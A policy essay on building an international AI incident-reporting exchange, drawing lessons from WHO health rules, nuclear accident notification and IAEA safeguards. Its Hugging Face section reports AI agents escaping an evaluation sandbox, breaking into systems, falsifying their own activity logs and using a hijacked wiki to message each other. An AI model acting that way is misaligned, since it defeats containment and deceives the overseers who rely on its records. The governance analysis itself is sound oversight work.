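The WHO must consult the government concerned before it shares information about a health event, but it does not need that government's consent. Under originator control, the rule intelligence services use, the government could refuse. An AI exchange could use the WHO's rule for warnings and keep originator control for sources and methods. If originator control also covered warnings, a government could report an incident on time and then stop the exchange from telling anyone else.

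The best-known use of the procedure for unofficial reports came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. According to the WHO's own timeline, it asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January, more than 24 hours later. The WHO had no power to enter Wuhan and check whether the information was complete.

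### How promptly and consistently countries notify

Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether officials in different countries apply Annex 2 the same way. In 2009 they sent ten invented events to 193 national focal points, 74 per cent of which responded, and asked a panel of experts to judge the same events. For the five events that the panel considered notifiable, a median of 82 per cent of focal points agreed. For the other five, the median was only 51 per cent, so about half of the focal points would have sent a report that the experts thought unnecessary.

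That error is tolerable, since an unnecessary report usually does less harm than a missed one. But the study only measured whether officials understood the test. It could not show whether their ministers would let them report a real outbreak, because a government loses nothing by reporting an invented one.

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan and colleagues, 2010) used the WHO's public outbreak notices from 1996 to 2009 to measure how quickly real outbreaks were discovered and reported. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14, and the time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. The regulations probably explain only part of the improvement, because they took effect in 2007 and the internet was spreading throughout the period. The study also omits outbreaks that governments managed to hide.

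Even in 2009, about two weeks typically passed before a 24-hour reporting deadline could begin to run. Most reporting deadlines for AI companies have the same weakness.

### A duty on the country that controls the source

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident places the duty differently. Governments adopted it five months after reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had found radioactive contamination that morning.

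The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility must then "forthwith" notify every state that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The notifying state then supplies further details, such as the cause, the weather and the likely path of the release. Recipients may use this information freely unless the sender provides it in confidence.

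The nuclear rule fits the AI incidents of 2026 better than the health rule does. A health-style duty would have fallen on Australia, which didn't know about the Medicare breach for 83 days. Under a nuclear-style duty, the United States would have had to tell Australia, because a US company ran the agent. But governments license nuclear plants and expect to hear about accidents at them, whereas the US government may not hear from OpenAI. The duty would therefore work only alongside a domestic law that requires companies to report incidents to their government.

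The nuclear convention is weaker when a government stays silent, because it has no counterpart to Article 9. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across most of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied having an accident there and sent no notification, so Europe had to rely on its own instruments to learn of the release. Because the levels abroad were too low to endanger health, Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

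An AI exchange should require both the country where the developer is based and the country where the damage occurs to report an incident. If either government loses interest, the other still has to report.

### Why governments stay silent

South Africa followed the regulations when its scientists found a new variant of the coronavirus in November 2021. It reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Britain banned flights from six southern African countries within hours. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and by 28 November, 56 countries had reportedly introduced travel measures over it. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe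 when the bans began.

The regulations are meant to limit such reactions. A government that refuses entry to travellers from an affected country must give the WHO its health reasons within 48 hours, and its measures may not restrict travel more than necessary. These rules did not protect South Africa, and other governments will have seen that.

Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007, when it had one of the world's worst outbreaks of the virus in people. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies were using Indonesian samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians would not be able to afford. The International Health Regulations require countries to send information but do not clearly require them to send samples.

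WHO members took until 2011 to agree on an answer, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that want them sign a contract. Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments. Options include donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as they produce it and reserving the same share for it at affordable prices. Manufacturers that use the WHO's network of influenza laboratories also pay a yearly contribution, originally $28 million in total, or half the network's running costs. The framework's main strength is that companies sign before a pandemic, when they still need the samples. It has not yet had to deliver vaccines in an influenza pandemic, and it covers no other disease.

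A small calculation shows how these cases bear on an AI exchange. As with the shelf-life model, the numbers are invented. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a government C and brings it a benefit B. If it stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability q. The government then pays C plus a penalty P for having hidden it. Reporting costs C − B and silence costs q(C + P) on average, so reporting is cheaper when

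q > (C − B)/(C + P)

With C = 10, B = 1 and P = 5, a government gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 60 per cent. Raising the benefit, B, to 4 lowers that threshold to 40 per cent. Also halving the cost of reporting, C, lowers it to 10 per cent.

A change of government can alter P suddenly. If the new government does not care what its allies think of it, P = 0, and in the first example it would report only if exposure were more than 90 per cent likely. It can also reject the benefits. But it has much less control over q, the chance of exposure, which depends on what companies, victims and outsiders reveal.

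For AI, C might include a foreign ban on a country's leading model or embarrassment over a badly secured portal. Members could promise to give written reasons within 48 hours for any restriction they base on another member's report. For B, they could offer whoever reports first the earliest access to patches and an explanation of the case, or a test by an institute with more equipment. These offers should be automatic, because a government considering a report can't count on an offer that the other members have to approve each time.

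### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It alerted the authorities before it knew whose agent was responsible, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal evaluation of hacking ability (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The victim therefore reported first, and for five days nobody outside OpenAI could have named the model on a reporting form. A first report to an exchange should be valid without the model's name.

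California officials did not consider the breach reportable under the state's AI law. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Only the law's category for a model that deceives its developer could have applied, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all of its conditions:

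- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have tried every available way to finish the task.
- The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the breach arguably passes. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly and thinks it covers the evaluation.
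- The event must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

They object that officials often can't answer such questions until they have the report. In the case of the breach, for example, the research organisation METR found in late August that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This evidence of deception came two weeks after the state had given its answer. METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access. Mission Local adds that OpenAI limited METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to 18 days of activity in June and July, although the company had noticed irregularities in May. The two organisations also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked.

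The EU's AI Office received a report from OpenAI. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in the next. The doubt comes partly from an exemption for research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was never released. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office's follow-up requests to the two companies covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use their models.

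OpenAI has reported less consistently on other incidents. In September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this incident either, but the Commission had already confirmed receiving a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission's own statement is the better evidence, but its spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived,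 so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the researchers published.

After the Hugging Face breach, a government relying on California's law would have received no information, while one with a confidentiality arrangement with the EU might have received some. Separate reporting laws are a nuisance for companies, but they give an exchange more than one source if a legislature or regulator changes its mind.

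### Two proposals for AI triggers

A trigger is a written condition that, when met, requires somebody to report an event. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance group, have designed one for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and checked it against the laws as of April 2026. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes its eight criteria, which officials apply in sequence.

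Officials first ask whether AI helped to cause the event and whether the law excludes the event, for instance because it is military. They then check for three conditions that call for immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet come to harm: a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody has stolen a model's weights, or the developer has lost control of a model. These conditions are modelled on the health regulations' list of diseases that countries must always report. If none applies, officials check whether to group the event with earlier ones that share its cause. They then grade the harm on a five-level scale and ask whether containing it requires help from other countries, whether permanent damage could affect them, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that exists elsewhere. Finally, they escalate the case, send an alert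 or discard the case.

The team tried this on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to nothing. In one alert case, a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed. Security researchers reached about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, but little harm followed. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The team filed this case under loss of control, yet it did not set off the immediate trigger, which suggests that two governments could easily disagree about what counts as loss of control. The team picked the cases itself and had to make judgement calls, so the exercise shows how the criteria work but not how often they would fail.

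*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI in September 2026, examines what companies have to tell regulators and makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU. The Hugging Face breach prompted several of them.

| Issue | Gomez and colleagues | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | An alert, if the weakness could affect other systems or countries | Mandatory reports, with independent investigation of serious cases |
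| Training, testing and internal use | Mainly concerned with risks that appear in production use | Expressly included |
| Encouraging candour | Mandatory reporting, because developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them | Pilots of safe harbours for early, candid reports |

The proposals fit together reasonably well, since GovAI's duties would supply regulators with information and the Arcadia criteria would help them decide what to send abroad. GovAI's brief, which came out after the Hugging Face breach, has safer wording on internal use, because someone could read the Arcadia paper as excluding an agent that escapes from an internal test. California already collects some information on internal use. State law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months, as Cal OES's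 *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. But these summaries cover risks that companies expect, and the companies write the assessments themselves.

Mandatory reports of near misses could overwhelm regulators, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting for less urgent events and would let companies combine and anonymise reports. An exchange could therefore require a short notice within 24 hours for the three immediate conditions and a monthly summary of near misses. The summaries would also supply the data to look for patterns across incidents, as Gomez and colleagues propose.

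A safe harbour protects a company from some or all of the legal consequences of what it reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommended one in 2024, before the 2026 incidents, because developers hesitate to disclose anything that exposes them to lawsuits. The protection should cover the report, not the conduct it describes. The law could bar a regulator from using a company's early notice as evidence against it, while still letting Hugging Face sue over the damage. A company that confides in a friendly regulator may face a hostile one three years later, so the protection should be in a statute and continue to cover reports made before any repeal.

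### Reports that bypass a government

A future US administration could order American developers to report incidents only to Washington, and then stop passing the reports on. The developers might well comply, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not object to the White House's September request about British testers. If that happened, the other members would still have a formal right to the reports but would receive none.

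The most important choice for surviving changes of government is therefore whether companies, researchers and affected users can report to the exchange directly. The WHO has said that more than 60 per cent of first outbreak reports come from unofficial sources. Among the AI incidents of 2026, the public likewise learned of the Hugging Face breach from the victim, of the RubyGems and German wiki incidents from outside researchers, and of the Gemini intrusions after a newspaper asked Google about them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Most of these were not safety incidents of the kind an exchange would handle, but they show how much a developer's own monitoring can miss.

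The health regulations suggest a procedure. If a hospital in Nairobi reported that an American company's agent had been changing its appointment records, the exchange's duty officer would check that the hospital exists and that its logs support the claim. The officer would then ask the American and Kenyan focal points to verify the report within 24 hours, and would contact the developer at the same time because the agent might still be running. If the American focal point answered, the report would proceed as usual. If it refused or did not reply, the exchange would send the other members a short warning, marked as unverified, with enough detail for them to check their own systems.

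Each kind of reporter has a different weakness. Companies know the most, but their home government can pressure them. Other members can counter this by making direct reporting a condition of selling in their markets, much as the EU already requires reports from American developers. If the US government prohibited such reports, the companies would have to break one law or the other, and nobody can be sure which. Researchers depend less on the developers' goodwill, but may fear prosecution under hacking laws. Users and victims in other countries are the hardest for a developer's government to silence, but they usually see only the effects. Some events leave no trace in a developer's systems. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give the example of state influence campaigns that only intelligence services and journalists detected.

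People who report against their government's wishes also need protection. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about the new disease on 30 December 2019. The police reprimanded him on 3 January, the day China answered the WHO. Under the health regulations, the WHO normally tells governments where an unofficial report came from and may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so. An AI exchange should instead keep sources confidential unless they agree to be identified. Its staff would still need to know who sent a report, because a company could otherwise use the channel to smear a competitor.

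Some governments will dislike an exchange that accepts complaints about them from strangers, and a few may refuse to join for that reason. But nearly every country has accepted Article 9, including many that tolerate little criticism at home. Direct reports could also reveal secrets, so the exchange should use a form that asks reporters to say what happened and which systems are at risk, and to leave out test materials and working attack code. The members should agree on direct reporting when they set up the exchange, because a government that has already decided to stop reporting is unlikely to vote for it.

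## Checking reports, and what is lost when checks stop

Companies and victims can expose an incident that a government leaves out, but members also need a way to judge the reports it does send and to notice when it stops sending them. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material since the early 1960s through checks known as safeguards. The convention on nuclear accidents relies on a state's own account, whereas safeguards let outsiders test what a state reports.

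### How the IAEA checks a declaration

Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Their agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) follow the model in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Plant operators measure what enters, leaves and stays in each part of a plant, and the government sends the accounts to the agency. Inspectors then take their own measurements and compare them with the accounts.

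Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. Its books should show 105 kg. If inspectors find 104.5 kg, the missing 0.5 kg is called "material unaccounted for". It may not be theft, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. The agency compares the gap with the expected measurement error. If the typical error is 0.3 kg, a gap of 0.5 kg could easily be chance, but a gap of 3 kg could not. Large plants are harder to check, because a 1 per cent measurement error on 800 kg is 8 kg.

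The IAEA calls eight kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its safeguards glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each nuclear material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
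| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion of nuclear material in about the time it takes to make the parts for a weapon. They should therefore normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

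A state could cheat between visits, for instance by borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves in and out of a room. Together with the accounts, they give the agency an unbroken record, called continuity of knowledge, that lets an inspector vouch for what happened between two checks. If something unusual happens, such as a loss of material, the state must send a special report without delay.

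All of this covers only the material and sites that a state has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it had a comprehensive agreement. The discovery of that programme and later events in North Korea persuaded the IAEA to look for undeclared activities too, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol give the agency more information and let inspectors into more places. The agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has both the agreement and the protocol in force.

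### Protecting what inspectors learn

Governments would not accept these checks if inspectors passed industrial secrets to competitors. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and may not give what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. Within the agency, only staff who need the information for their duties may see it. The agency may give its board specific details only as far as the work requires, and may publish summaries only if the board approves and the states directly concerned agree.

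If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine the drawings on the state's premises. The agency then holds no copy, but the drawings must stay available for inspectors to examine again. An AI exchange could use the same arrangement for a developer's logs or an institute's test tasks. But as with query access, the exchange would lose its evidence if the host government ended access.

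The agency's findings are most likely to leak once they reach governments. On 13 November 2026 it sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and both the Associated Press and Reuters had seen it the same day. Liechtenstein adds that Iran has complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed the need for confidentiality. A state that fears inspectors' data could help someone choose targets has a reason to withhold the data, whether or not this has ever happened. An exchange should therefore tell its members whether a report passed a check, and leave the underlying logs where they are.

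### Iran's retreat from inspection

The sequence began with a change of government in Washington. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the EU to limit its nuclear work and accept extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its own commitments one by one, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. The table draws on two IAEA reports, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

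| Date | What Iran stopped or the agency lost | What the agency could no longer state |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The Additional Protocol, early notice of new plants, access to centrifuge workshops | That Iran had no undeclared material or activities |
| June 2022 | The cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 deal | How many centrifuges Iran had made, or how much heavy water and uranium concentrate |
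| June 2025 | Accounts from nearly all declared sites, access to the bombed ones | The size, make-up and whereabouts of the enriched uranium |

Iran cut off monitoring in stages. For part of 2021 the cameras kept running while Iran held the recordings, and inspectors had trouble reaching their equipment to service it. In September of that year the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined", according to Crisis Group. Nine months later Iran removed the equipment.

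Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the country's Supreme National Security Council found that certain conditions had been met. The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

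Iran argued in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February. The threats are a real obstacle, but they don't explain why Iran has also withheld written accounts, which don't require anyone to visit a bombed site.

Since the second round of attacks, Bushehr, a nuclear power plant, appears to be the only site inspectors have visited. Liechtenstein writes that this has been the case since June 2025, which seems slightly wrong. According to Israel National News, the agency's February 2026 report recorded at least one visit to each undamaged facility except a power plant under construction at Karun.

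At the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran had told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. The day before the war began, Iran had declared an enrichment plant. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but had to cancel, and they have never seen it. The agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

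Before the war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should have verified it about 17 times since. The agency has not accused Iran of diverting any of it, and its evidence would not support that claim. In January 2026 it told Iran that without accounts and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place.

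### Why a later inspection cannot fill the gap

Suppose Iran let the inspectors back into every workshop tomorrow and showed them all the centrifuges it admitted to having. The number still hidden would be

Hidden = B + P − D − S

where B is the last verified count, P the number Iran has made since, D the number destroyed and S the number on show. Inspectors can count S exactly. P was knowable only while someone was watching the workshops. Iran could hand over production records, but inspectors would have nothing independent to compare them with. The agency has concluded that it will not be possible to restore this part of its knowledge.

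It describes the loss of knowledge about the enriched uranium as urgent to address, but not as irreparable. The starting figure is good, since inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg, and the uranium can be weighed again. But a shortfall could mean either that material is under rubble or that somebody moved it. Iran wrote on the first day of the war that it would take "special measures" to protect its material, and satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where it had stored some of it.

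North Korea destroyed evidence of this kind before it left. Its comprehensive agreement took effect in 1992, and inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It refused them access to two waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision a day before it took effect. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors record where each rod had been. The rods' positions would have helped show how much plutonium the reactor had made in earlier years, but that information was lost once workers mixed the rods up, even though the rods still existed.

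North Korea froze the reactor later that year under a deal with the United States, and inspectors stayed to watch it. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The agency has since had to rely mainly on satellite images.

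Under the model text, a comprehensive agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so leaving the treaty ends the duty to accept inspectors. Iran is still a member, so the agency can demand access, report every quarter that it has not received it, and visit Bushehr. But the agency can observe little more of the most important material in Iran than it can in North Korea. Staying in an arrangement preserves a legal claim and makes it easier to resume checks, but it doesn't ensure that the record continues.

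### Safeguards that stay with the material

A narrow check can work in a state that would not accept a broad one. Before the NPT, the agency made item-specific agreements, which cover only listed things, such as a reactor one country has sold to another and the fuel inside it. These agreements are still used in India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which has joined the NPT. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded the listed items in all three countries had stayed in peaceful use that year. The agreements do not let inspectors draw conclusions about these countries' weapons programmes.

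*The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), which sets the rules for these agreements, also applies safeguards to what a state makes from the supplied material. If a reactor turns safeguarded uranium into plutonium, the plutonium comes under safeguards too. The rules call it "desirable" for agreements to continue this protection, but they also let safeguards lapse when an agreement expires. From the mid-1970s, the agency's board expected new agreements to keep safeguards on supplied material for as long as it was usable.

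A dispute over India's Tarapur power plant shows why the wording matters. The United States had supplied fuel for the plant under an agreement that expired in 1993, and the two governments disagreed about whether safeguards on the used fuel continued after it expired. India settled the question in practice by accepting a new agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement normally suspends older item-specific ones, which can in principle revive if the state leaves the NPT. North Korea signed an item-specific agreement in 1977 for a small Soviet research reactor. That agreement has not brought inspectors back, because a legal right of access has little effect when the state refuses to let them in.

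An institute that lends out a biological test set could attach similar terms. The restrictions would cover the tasks, any translation or summary of them and any model trained on them, and would last until the owner lifts them, even if the exchange itself has ended. Compliance would be harder to check than with plutonium, which leaves a shortfall when someone moves it. A test set can be copied without changing the original, and an inspector who finds one copy learns nothing about any others. The terms would give the owner clear grounds to complain about a breach, but the owner would have control only if it kept the test set on its own server.

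### Checking incidents that nobody can weigh

AI incidents are harder still to check. If neither the developer's logs nor the portal's logs show that an agent entered a portal, no later inspection will find the entry. If a government reports three incidents in a year, an exchange cannot tell whether it had three or 300, because there is no opening stock to compare the count with. An exchange is also unlikely to get a right to inspect companies soon. Even the investigators whom OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face breach saw only part of the record.

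An exchange could still adopt some of the agency's habits. The agency lists when it last verified each part of Iran's programme, and an exchange could do the same for each member and each type of report. It could also borrow the phrase "not able to verify", which it can use about a silent government without accusing it of hiding anything. The frequency of checks should again depend on how fast harm can follow. A monthly check would be far too slow for stolen model weights, which a thief can copy within hours, but it would be enough for a gradual rise in near misses.

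For the checks themselves, an exchange needs substitutes for scales, seals and cameras.

**Retained logs.** Companies could keep logs of their agents' actions for at least two years, the minimum the agency's 1968 rules set for nuclear records. Each company would also send the exchange a daily hash of its log, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but if anyone later alters the log, it will no longer match the hash. Several members should hold copies of the hashes, so that they survive if one government loses its copy.

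If a government blocked checks for two years and its successor allowed them again, investigators could still read the logs from the gap, which inspectors could not do for Iran's centrifuges. But a hash only proves that a log has not changed since the company sealed it, not that the log was complete or true to begin with. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had falsified parts of their own activity logs, so agents must not be able to write to the system that records them. Iran's custody of the camera recordings in 2021 is also a warning, because if only one side can reach a log, the company or its government can still delete it.

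**Repeat evaluations.** A second institute could rerun a random sample of another's tests, much as inspectors take their own measurements. Suppose an American institute reports that a model completed 70 of 100 dangerous tasks, and a Japanese one gets 83 out of 100 with fresh tasks of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.83 × 0.17/100) ≈ 0.059

so chance alone would usually produce a gap of up to about 12 points. A gap of 13 deserves a question. A government that shaved five points off a result would probably escape notice, and even with 400 tasks each the margin would be about 6 points. This check is therefore good at catching a finding that someone has gutted, and poor at catching one that someone has softened.

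It also assumes that both institutes test in the same way, which the Network's joint exercises showed to be difficult, and that they test the same model. Developers update their models often, so nobody can repeat a test unless the developer keeps the tested version. Otherwise the information is lost permanently, as it was when North Korea's fuel rods were mixed up. Access is another weak point, as Britain found in September 2026. Retesting models after release would be safer from political interference, but it comes too late to prevent a launch.

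**Cross-checks.** Companies, victims and governments often learn of the same incident separately, and the overlap between their reports gives a rough idea of how many incidents nobody reported. Epidemiologists and ecologists use this method to count people or animals they cannot see. If one source reports n₁ incidents, another reports n₂, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

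Suppose a government reports 40 incidents in a year and victims report 30, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total is 100 incidents. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 are missing from both.

When a government changes, the more useful figure is the share of victim-reported incidents that the government also reported, here 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. Suppose a new government takes office and its reports fall from 40 to 10. If there are simply fewer incidents, victims' reports should fall too and the share should stay near 40 per cent. If victims still report 30 incidents and the government reports only three of them, the share has dropped to 10 per cent, and the government has probably stopped passing incidents on. A fall that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But if victims report only five incidents a year, a fall from two matches to none would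 happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so a new exchange should be slow to draw conclusions.

The estimate of the total also assumes that the sources are independent, which they often are not. If a company tells its victims about an incident and they then report it, the overlap grows and the estimated number of missing incidents is too low. Incidents that neither side is likely to notice also make this estimate too low. The exchange should therefore record how each reporter found out.

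A nil return is a statement that nothing reportable occurred. Without one, members have to guess whether a silent government had nothing to report or has stopped reporting. If a government sends one report every two months on average, the chance of six months without any is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, so partners might wait half a year before becoming suspicious. If every member had to send a return each month, partners would notice a lapse at the first missed deadline.

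Nobody can tell from a missing return whether the office is understaffed or has been ordered not to report, but someone can telephone that week and ask. A false return is more serious, because an official who has signed a statement that nothing happened has either lied or failed to look, and can't plead confusion as easily as one who sent nothing. This raises the penalty for hiding an incident, P in the earlier calculation. Even a government that doesn't care about the penalty has to choose between leaving a visible gap and making a statement that a victim's report may contradict.

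Nil returns easily become a formality. The form should therefore require the official to record how they checked for incidents: how many companies the office asked, how many answered, which period the companies' log searches covered and how many reports fell below the trigger. A busy office can provide this information in an hour.

The Medicare breach shows how much a return's usefulness depends on the search behind it. Australia could honestly have signed nil returns for June, July and August 2026, because it didn't know about the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a company return for that month, due in early September, would have disclosed it about a week sooner. If OpenAI had also had to search each month's logs before signing, its June return, due about two weeks after the breach, could have disclosed it more than two months before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

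## Choosing the legal form and the exit rules

Monthly returns, log searches and repeat tests depend on a government's promise to keep doing them. Governments can put that promise in a treaty, a political declaration, a memorandum between agencies or a domestic law. The choice affects how long the exchange takes to set up and how quickly a new government can withdraw from it.

### Four legal forms

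| Form | What it takes to make | How fast one government can undo it | What partners would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Negotiation, signature and usually a vote in parliament | Usually 6 or 12 months after formal notice | A letter with a date on it |
| Political declaration | Leaders' signatures | The same day | Possibly nothing |
| Memorandum between agencies | Two ministers or agency heads | On paper, after whatever notice it sets; in practice, the day staff stop working on it | Possibly nothing |
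| Domestic statute | A vote in the legislature | As long as a repeal takes, or on its expiry date if it has one | A public vote or a missed deadline |

A treaty is harder to leave mainly because leaving takes time and happens in public. Under the default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that gives notice keeps all its duties until the notice period ends, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed before then (Helfer 2012, *Terminating Treaties*). A government therefore can't escape responsibility for hiding an incident by leaving the treaty.

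Treaties also take longer to put in place. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States, have not. A treaty can take effect sooner if fewer states have to join first. The convention on nuclear accidents took effect six months after the Chernobyl explosion because it needed only three.

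Leaving a treaty requires much less agreement than joining one. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. A president could likewise decide alone to end an information exchange that 67 senators had to approve, although the decision would not take effect immediately.

A memorandum may outlast a minister because few people care about it, it needs no vote and costs little, and the officials who run it usually stay when the minister leaves. The British-Canadian partnership on AI has continued in this way under new prime ministers in both countries. But such an arrangement can also end without an announcement. The American institute, for example, was absent from the Network's last joint test and gave no explanation, either by letter or in public. Agencies can reduce this risk by publishing the memorandum, naming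 an office instead of a person on each side, and confirming in writing every year that the memorandum is still in force.

A declaration is weaker still, because a new government can ignore it without formally withdrawing. But it can gather many signatures in a day, as Finland's Call for Control did, and it gives opposition politicians a promise to quote.

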